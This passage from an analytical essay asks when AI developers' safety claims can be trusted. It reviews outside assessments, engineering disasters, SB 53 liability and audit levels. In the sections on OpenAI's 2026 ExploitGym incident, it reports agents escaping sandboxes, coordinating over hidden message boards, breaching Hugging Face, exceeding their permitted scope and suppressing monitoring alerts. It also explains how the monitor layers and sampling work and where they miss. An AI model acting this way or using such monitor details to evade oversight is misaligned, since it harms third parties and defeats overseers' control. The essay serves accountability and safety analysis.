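| DeepMind on scheming, 2025 | Barrett's review team | Severe harm may not require top human-level stealth | Reviewers found weak support for the claim, and record no revision |
| Anthropic on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | METR | Reviewers had to take many answers on trust | Broad agreement |
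| Anthropic on sabotage by Opus 4.6, 2026 | METR | Awareness of tests may have weakened the evidence | Broad agreement, and a revised report |
| Anthropic on automated research, 2026 | METR | The argument omits acceleration before full automation | METR expected revisions |

None of the four reviews records a developer withdrawing its conclusion. Two describe revisions that Anthropic had made or was expected to make to its report. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument raised objections that lowered the confidence a reader should have in it, but they did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Four reviews, three of them involving the same developer and the same reviewer, is too small a sample to show much about what would happen if a less cooperative company had to defend its claims.

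The developers may have been right, since the models of 2025 were less capable than today's and a sloppy argument can have a true conclusion. Another possible explanation is that the models were already in use when the reviews appeared, and a company has more to lose by admitting a mistake once a model has customers than before release. Reviewers could have more influence if they saw the argument while the developer could still delay the release, which is one reason to write safety cases during training.

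The strength of a favourable review as evidence depends on how likely the reviewer was to object if the claim were false. METR was in a good position to notice faulty inferences, and it did notice several, so its agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's reasoning had no glaring flaw. False or missing facts would have been much harder to notice, because the reviewers got most of their facts from the developer. Suppose an assessor of M's safety case had an 80 percent chance of catching an error in the argument but only a 20 percent chance of catching one in the log. If a clean review is certain when there is no error, it has a likelihood ratio of 5 against a bad argument but only 1.25 against a bad log, so someone worried about the log would learn very little from it.

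## What happened when accepted safety claims proved false?

Outside reviewers have seldom overturned a developer's safety claims, but later events have shown several to be false. After an accident, an investigator can ask what people had claimed, what evidence they had, why the claim was false, and whether the evidence justified believing it at the time. The answer to the last question determines whether the failure counts as bad luck, an overlooked defeater or careless reasoning.

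Hindsight distorts that last answer. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. They judged that ending much more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. An investigator can't forget the accident, but can limit the evidence to records that predate it and ask whether a competent reader of those records would have objected.

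### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The claim was that the remaining risks to the fleet were tolerable. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. On paper, this was a strong arrangement because the builder knew the aircraft, the customer would bear the risk, and there was an outside check on both.

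Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but had presented the work to its customer as finished without disclosing this. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on inadequate grounds and rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the danger, and that the aircraft would not have been lost.

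One crash doesn't prove that a risk was intolerable, because a tolerable risk is not zero. But the inquiry also found that the hazard had existed for decades and that the people responsible had logged it with the wrong rating. Anyone reading that log in 2005, the year before the crash, could have seen how many hazards remained unresolved. The judgment that the reasoning was careless therefore depends little on hindsight.

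Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people who wrote the safety case already believed its conclusion, so the gaps in their evidence didn't trouble them. The thirty-year record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet with a 9.5 percent chance of such a fire every year would still have a 5 percent chance of going thirty years without one. The aircraft had also changed over that time, as engineers added equipment that increased the risk, including the equipment for refuelling in the air.

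### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Rushby calculates that well-founded confidence in a system, together with a record of use without failure, is enough to certify it. He argues that two other disasters were failures of the assurance process and don't invalidate this calculation. He says that the Fukushima meltdown involved an inappropriate assessment of hazards, and that the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX "appears to have violated every principle and process of safety engineering".

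TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, relied on a 2002 estimate that a tsunami there would reach at most 5.7 metres. In 2008, a calculation for the company put the height at up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for further study and left the defences as they were, and in March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the plant. The belief that the site was safe from flooding may have been defensible in 2002, but by 2008 TEPCO had a specific reason to doubt it.

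The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in this software. In 2018 and 2019, two crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died. Boeing had also given the software more power over the aircraft than the original assessment covered, without redoing the assessment. The assumption about pilots was an error of judgement, but failing to redo the assessment was careless.

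Rushby's defence is partly fair, since no calculation can be right about a procedure that people didn't follow. But if every disaster counts as a failure to follow the procedure, no disaster could be evidence against the method. Regulators allowed both the plant and the aircraft to operate, so they hadn't spotted the failures in time. Anyone who uses 90 percent as the chance that an approved system is sound should include the chance that its assurance failed unnoticed.

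### OpenAI's isolated test environments

A developer has to let a model try to hack to find out how well it can, so testing one safety claim depends on another, that the test itself is safe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure their full ability, the company switched off the filters that block hacking in its products and used models that were less inclined to refuse. Safety therefore depended mainly on keeping the agents (copies of the models working on their own) off the internet.

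On July 21, after the claim had failed, OpenAI (2026) stated that the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages. As evidence, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff had tested and validated the sandbox. That account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the following sequence of events.

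| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents in the package service | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and getting forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service | Responders traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue |
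| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | The security team opened an incident and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages |
| July 8 | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Hacking tests resumed after the rebuild |
| July 9–13 | Broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | OpenAI was not running its monitors for misbehaviour on these tests |
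| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected its own tests to the attack four days later.

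The isolation claim was false because the package service contained flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents found them. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Many already had the right answer but believed that the marking program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into another company didn't raise their scores.

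OpenAI also found that during an earlier training run, the agents had become increasingly likely to probe their surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. How secure an environment needs to be may depend on how persistent the model is.

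### Was OpenAI's belief in its isolation justified?

Whether OpenAI's belief was justified depends on the date. Until late May, it had some grounds, because staff had tested the sandbox and the maker of the package service didn't know about the flaws. But ExploitGym measures skill at finding such flaws, and the sandbox gave the agents access to a shared piece of software. Nobody could have foreseen the specific flaws, but somebody could have foreseen that an agent might use that skill on the sandbox instead of the task. The failure at this stage therefore looks more like an overlooked defeater than bad luck.

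After late May, part of the company had evidence that an agent had internet access, which contradicted the claim that agents had none. This contradiction was clear without hindsight. Hindsight does make it easy to exaggerate how alarming the signs looked, and nobody reading the first messages could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. But the evidence was a rebutting defeater, in the terms used earlier, and continuing to rely on isolation was careless reasoning.

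However, the people who relied on the claim did not always have the evidence against it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board. Given what they knew, their decision to rebuild the service and resume testing may have been reasonable. Some philosophers use the term "normative defeater" for evidence that a person doesn't have but ought to have. A company that makes a claim on behalf of all its staff ought to have the evidence its staff have, so the leaders' ignorance may excuse them without justifying the company's belief.

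Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, identified a related mistake a month before OpenAI published its dates. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he criticised the company for relying on a static assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. An agent may gain new tools and access during a long task, and he argued that staff should reconsider after each change whether to let it continue. By that standard, they should have reconsidered when the model gained administrator access in June.

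Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the six weeks in which OpenAI's staff saw the warnings. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of what they knew then and why they carried on. That account does include embarrassing facts, such as the company's acknowledgment that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

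The incident is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. After the attack, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. In that test, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make such compromises more than a hundred times rarer. This gives customers some reassurance, although OpenAI designed the test itself. In July, however, the company was running its models without those protections, so their effect in the product was no reason to think the July tests were safe.

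### Three organisations and a misconfigured test

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems before release.

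Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, had assumed that a hacking test would stay inside the test environment. But a misconfiguration is a simpler mistake than an unknown flaw. Staff can only infer whether a sandbox would contain a skilled attacker, whereas they can measure whether a test machine has a working internet connection by trying to connect. Few safety questions about AI can be measured so directly.

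The presumption should therefore be that the error was careless, though records from before April could change that. If staff checked the connection properly and somebody later altered a setting, the failure would be closer to an overlooked defeater. If nobody checked, it would be hard to call the belief justified, however safe the tests had seemed.

The near-simultaneous disclosures also show that developers' claims failed together. At least three companies had assumed, in some form, that their test environments were separate from the outside world. Anthropic's models had been getting out since April and OpenAI's since May, but months without a reported escape could have looked like good evidence for that assumption.

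### The escape after the repairs

In August, OpenAI strengthened its test environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter limits on network access, continuous security testing and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. The company kept many tasks on hold until it could move them to the new environments. It also extended its monitoring and told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

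In September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. It resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

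The narrow claim that the environment was isolated was therefore false again. OpenAI had better evidence for it this time than in the spring, because its staff had spent weeks looking for ways out. They still missed a configuration error, which is the sort of fault such a search should find. This overlooked defeater was less forgivable because Anthropic's announcement had already shown that configuration errors can let a model out.

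The broader claim held up better. OpenAI had stopped relying on containment alone, so a false belief about the sandbox didn't leave the model unwatched for weeks. In November, OpenAI wrote that the July attack showed why it should not depend only on sandboxes. Engineers judge a safety case partly by what happens when one of its claims fails. In July, nothing else was in place to stop the agents quickly, but in September the monitors gave staff a chance to intervene.

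### Would the new monitors have stopped the July attack?

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to the Tribune.

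That is a claim about what people and machines would have done, and the replay is indirect evidence for it. The monitors raised an alarm on a recording. Concluding that the company is safer means assuming that the alarm would work on escapes unlike this one, that staff would have acted on it, and that agents would behave the same way with the monitors running.

The first assumption is doubtful because the monitors' builders already knew what had happened in the attack. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to make a monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack, and the system in the October replay may have benefited from this work. Suppose a monitor that is good at catching new kinds of escape would raise an alarm on the July recording 99 percent of the time, and one that recognises only July's kind would do so 90 percent of the time.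 The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so passing the replay barely helps a reader tell which kind of monitor it is. A monitor that raised an alarm at everything would also pass, so the reader needs to know how often the monitor raises false alarms.

Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language news report, describes how OpenAI tries to allow for the unfamiliar. The first layer of the system consists of probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, at the price of extra false alarms. OpenAI is still evaluating whether these probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they pass to the next layer, where another model reads the agent's recent conversation and reasoning. If the probes missed a new kind of escape completely, and the next layer recognised it whenever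 it saw it, the chance of catching it within *n* independently sampled pieces of activity would be

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

or 64 percent for 20 pieces and 95 percent for 60. Random sampling is therefore quite good at catching a long campaign by many agents and poor at catching one quick act.

The second assumption is that somebody would have acted. In June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the message board, but the test continued. In May, a team noticed the problem without any new monitor. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first internet access and the attack, so an extra 30 hours would not have helped staff who reacted as they did in June. The new rule that staff should pause a serious case within 30 minutes addresses this weakness, but a replay can't test the rule, because nobody in the replay had to decide whether to interrupt an expensive test.

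The third assumption is that the agents would do the same things under observation, which a recording can't test because it can't react to a monitor. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, in a lawsuit filed in November, notes that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The July agents also wrote candidly about what they were doing. One noted in its reasoning that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, perhaps beyond its permitted scope. A model with as much control over its written reasoning as GPT-6 Astra might leave less for a monitor to read.

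The September escape is better evidence than the replay because it was real, it used a different route, and the monitors' builders had not seen it beforehand. If a generally good monitor would catch such an escape 90 percent of the time and a narrow one 30 percent of the time, catching it favors the generally good monitor by a likelihood ratio of 3. But people mostly hear about the escapes that somebody detects. If the monitors missed another one in September, OpenAI may not know about it, so a single catch within 15 minutes doesn't establish a success rate. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. A stronger test would have outsiders stage kinds of escapes that the builders haven't seen, and record how many the system catches and how quickly staff respond.

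### How the law treats a reasonable but false statement

A developer that made a false safety claim may have to defend it in court, where the difference between an honest mistake and a justified one can matter a great deal. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors expected to receive it as a matter of course, but the Board refused it for most of the route. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they had said. Fraud required a statement that the speaker knew to be false, did not believe, or made without caring whether it was true. The next year, Parliament changed the rule for company prospectuses so that directors also needed reasonable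 grounds for their belief.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The rule doesn't apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

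The exemption requires both good faith, which concerns what the speaker believed, and reasonableness, which concerns the grounds for that belief. Together these requirements come close to the majority's idea of a justified belief, because a developer with good reasons may be wrong without breaking the law. An honest developer with poor reasons, like the directors in the tramway case, would not qualify.

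Suppose that M's developer publishes Claim 2, that M cannot carry out a damaging attack without expert help, and the claim proves false. The exemption should protect the developer if the cause was bad luck after careful testing, but not if the staff knew that the practice server had crashed during forty of the attempts and counted them as failures anyway. An overlooked defeater is harder to judge, because a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have thought of it at that date. The ban on *misleading* statements also matters, because "M failed all 300 attempts" could be literally true and still mislead if the developer left out that M had recognised the tests.

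"Under the circumstances" should also help a court resist hindsight, because it refers to the circumstances when the developer made the statement. But a statement that was reasonable on May 1 may be unreasonable on June 1 if staff have since seen an agent on the internet. The wording of the exemption doesn't make clear whose knowledge counts when the person writing the statement hasn't heard from the team that saw the agent, or whether leaving an old claim on a website amounts to making it again.

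The law is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. If "damaging" in Claim 2 means that one firm loses $5 million, a false claim about such a loss may fall outside SB 53. A statement that tests run in isolation could count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but a developer could dispute that.

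The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The American think tank AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* argues that the July attack would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. In California, most of the reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the July attack did not cause. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July agents fit that description.

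### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

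The press reports identify two legal grounds and mention no claim under SB 53. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or comfort. The other is a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, a description that fits California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because its models ignored instructions, cheated on tasks, deceived monitors and attacked third parties. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports.

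If a developer believed its own false claims, its liability can depend on which law is applied. California courts generally treat a practice as fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, without requiring proof that the business meant to deceive anyone.

| Rule | Honest belief, poor grounds | Honest belief, good grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, as in *Derry v Peek* | Not liable | Not liable |
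| SB 53 | Can be liable | Exempt |
| Fraudulent practices under the Unfair Competition Law | Can be liable | Can be liable |

Knowledge may be more important in a nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld most of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's use of "knowingly" suggests a similar approach. The strongest evidence of knowledge would be what staff saw in May and June, because it predates the attack.

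The phrase "entirely foreseeable" needs care, because Fischhoff's readers got this kind of judgement wrong. Nobody could have foreseen the particular flaws in the package service. But liability doesn't generally depend on foreseeing every detail, and the state can argue that OpenAI could have foreseen a breakout attempt by models it was testing for their hacking skill. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that nobody knew about the flaws. If both are right, much depends on how well OpenAI tested the sandbox and what it did after late May. Internal records would help to answer that, and Axios reported in August that several state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve them.

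OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

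Most of this describes what OpenAI did after July, which matters for what the court should order now but is weak evidence of whether its earlier claims were justified. The point about other labs is more relevant, because it is harder to fault a company for omitting a precaution that nobody takes, but it isn't decisive. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, barges sank in a storm that their tugs could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court still found the tugs' owner at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

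## When is it reasonable to rely on a developer's claim one cannot check?

An outsider can reasonably rely on a claim they cannot check when they have grounds for thinking that the developer knows whether it is true and would have reported bad news, and when the consequences of being wrong are minor enough to accept. Someone who reads about Model M on a news site can judge some of this without seeing the test log.

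### Taking someone's word

Philosophers call what people learn from being told "testimony". In 1985, John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that somebody else has that evidence. He thought that laypeople who insist on judging everything for themselves often end up with less well-founded beliefs than those who defer to experts. Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have made the measurement alone. M's managing director relies on the head of security in the same way.

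In 1991, Hardwig argued that we can rely on experts in this way only if they are honest, competent and conscientious, and have a good sense of the limits of their own knowledge. M's testers might meet the first three conditions but not the fourth if they honestly report 300 carefully run attempts without realising how little practice tasks reveal about real networks.

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker. David Hume held that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that what people say usually matches the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally, and rightly, disposed to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge defended a modern version of Reid's view in 1993, arguing that we may accept what we are told unless we have stronger reasons not to.

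C. A. J. Coady objects that nobody has checked enough testimony to justify trusting it by Hume's standard, because most of what we think we know about other people's reliability came from other people. Elizabeth Fricker replies that a right to believe what we are told by default would permit gullibility, and that adults can watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject.

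The dispute matters less for safety claims than for a stranger's directions. Burge's permission to believe what we are told no longer applies once the listener has a reason for doubt, and readers of M's announcement have at least two. The developer makes money if they believe it, and several developers' claims about isolated test environments have recently proved false. Both sides would therefore advise an outsider to seek independent support.

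### Choosing whom to believe

In 2001, Alvin Goldman considered how a novice could judge between two experts who disagree when the novice cannot follow their technical reasons. The novice can still consider how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Goldman thought a novice could notice when one expert keeps answering objections and the other doesn't, though he admitted that this may favor quick debaters. M's developer has published a number and a conclusion but no argument connecting them, so critics have nothing to answer. A developer that publishes its safety case and replies to named reviewers gives outsiders more evidence, even if they can follow only part of the exchange.

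Counting the experts who agree overstates the evidence for a claim. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A follower who would agree whether or not the guru was right adds no evidence, because that agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Few AI experts are followers of that sort, but ten commentators who found M's announcement plausible may all have relied on the developer. One expert who had run the stand-in tasks independently would provide stronger evidence than all ten.

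Credentials are of limited help so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an accreditation scheme for AI auditors and a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. For now, outsiders can consult scorecards. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, OpenAI led in risk assessment, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54 percent.

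Both scorecards rank the same company first, but they give credit for what companies publish, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice. Ranking first is also only a modest reason to trust the company when the median score is 18 percent.

M's developer has an obvious interest in a favourable verdict, so what it admits against that interest deserves more weight. When OpenAI wrote that it would probably fail to catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose, readers had little reason to doubt it. A company could make small admissions to win trust for a large claim, but this admission was not small. Critics have interests too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the sharpest attacks on OpenAI's outside assessments, ends by disclosing that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Several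 people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that carry out such assessments. An interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to want support from someone who doesn't share it.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people can follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Outsiders can rarely check safety claims this way. Months without an attack would not confirm the claim that M cannot carry one out, though a single attack would refute it. Companies also make promises that nobody can hold them to. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and some later frameworks had weaker commitments than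 earlier ones, with no clear explanation. An outsider may therefore learn most from whether a company kept small, specific promises, such as publishing a report on time or giving assessors the access it announced.

### How sure is sure enough?

How much evidence to ask for depends on what would happen if the claim were false. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making this judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

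Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept any claim, because they can report its probability and let others decide. M's developer could publish a probability of 94 percent and leave the decision to a regulator. Rudner had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports 94 percent has accepted the claim that the probability is 94 percent.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such judgements also enter much earlier. Several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and reported different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer than about reporting a false one will count more borderline slides as tumours. M's testers face the same choice when M gets into a practice server but can't retrieve the file. If they mark that as a failure, they are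 deciding which mistake matters more, and readers who see only "300 failures" cannot tell that they did so.

The effect of the stakes is easy to calculate. Let *G* be the gain from relying on a claim that is true, *L* the loss from relying on one that is false, and *p* the probability that it is true. Relying on it pays on average only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

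If the gain and the loss are equal, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the claim has to be more than 99 percent likely. The formula assumes that the same person gets the gain and suffers the loss. In M's case the developer collects the revenue while a hospital suffers the attack, so even an honest developer may accept less confidence than the hospital would.

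### What the developer leaves out

Incentives do much of their damage through the choice of what to publish. Suppose M's developer ran five different batteries of tests and announced only the result of one in which M failed everything. On the earlier figures, an able M that tries its best has a 10 percent chance of a clean result on any one battery. A single battery chosen in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 10. But if the results are independent, the chance that an able M gets at least one clean result in five is

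$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

so the ratio falls to about 2.4. An assessor who started with a 10 percent chance that M has the ability should end up at 4.4 percent instead of 1.1, and every word of the announcement could be true. The developer could avoid this by naming its tests in advance and reporting all the results.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that if a seller could easily prove that its product is good, buyers should take a refusal to do so as a sign that it isn't. AI developers can reply that they have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping attack methods from criminals and trade secrets from rivals. These reasons are often genuine, which makes them believable even when a developer is using them to hide safety problems.

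An auditor can examine confidential material without publishing it, so confidentiality is a weak reason for a developer to withhold evidence from everyone outside the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). Ordinary readers can't judge the justification, but they can ask whether the developer showed the material to anyone outside the company.

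### Are costly acts better evidence?

Safety claims are easy to make, so outsiders often look at what a developer is willing to give up. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training (the first long stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that a delay of at least six weeks was substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

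In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed that a costly act can be informative if its cost differs between the kinds of people an observer wants to tell apart. An employer can learn something from a degree that teaches nothing useful, for example, if able people find it easier to get than others do. A six-week delay probably costs a careful developer about as much as a careless one, so it is informative mainly if a careless one would see less to gain from it. A careless developer might still delay for the reputation, because its computers aren't ready, or in the hope that lawmakers will slow its rivals as well. Amodei used the same post to call for a law that would control the pace of development across the industry. None of this shows that his stated reasons were false. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's old schedule, so they have to take even the existence of the delay on the company's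 word.

Outsiders can more easily check that a company has shelved a product, because it never goes on sale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. This shows that a review at OpenAI can end in a refusal, which makes the company's approvals stronger evidence of safety. If a company would release every model, safe or not, its decision to release one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety. If it would stop half of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones, the ratio is 2, because a safe model would be twice as likely to be released as an unsafe one. However, the decision to shelve one model is not itself evidence that OpenAI's other models are safe, and it is a reason to look harder at GPT-6 Astra, the closest relative that customers can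 buy.

A pause after an accident is weaker evidence that a developer is careful. OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September escape was sensible, but a careless company might have done the same with the press and regulators watching.

A developer's sacrifices are therefore better evidence of how seriously it takes safety than its statements are, but they are not much better as evidence for a particular safety claim. For example, Anthropic's six weeks do not show whether its next model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

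### What can an outside assessor find out?

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims, protect against blind spots, and make its models' abilities and risks more transparent. Checking a claim can take little work. If forty of M's 300 recorded failures were really server crashes, an assessor who read the full records of 30 of those failures, chosen at random, would find at least one crash about 99 percent of the time. This works only if the assessor chooses the sample and the developer hands over the original records.

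Finding blind spots takes longer. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have worse judgement than human researchers.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit has ruled out.

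| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, using several versions of the model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews and the model without its safeguards | Sloppy practice, and results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
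| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

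In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable, AAL-2 soon would be, and AAL-4 was infeasible. Their rough cost estimates ranged from $300,000 for the lowest level to several million dollars a year for the top two. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

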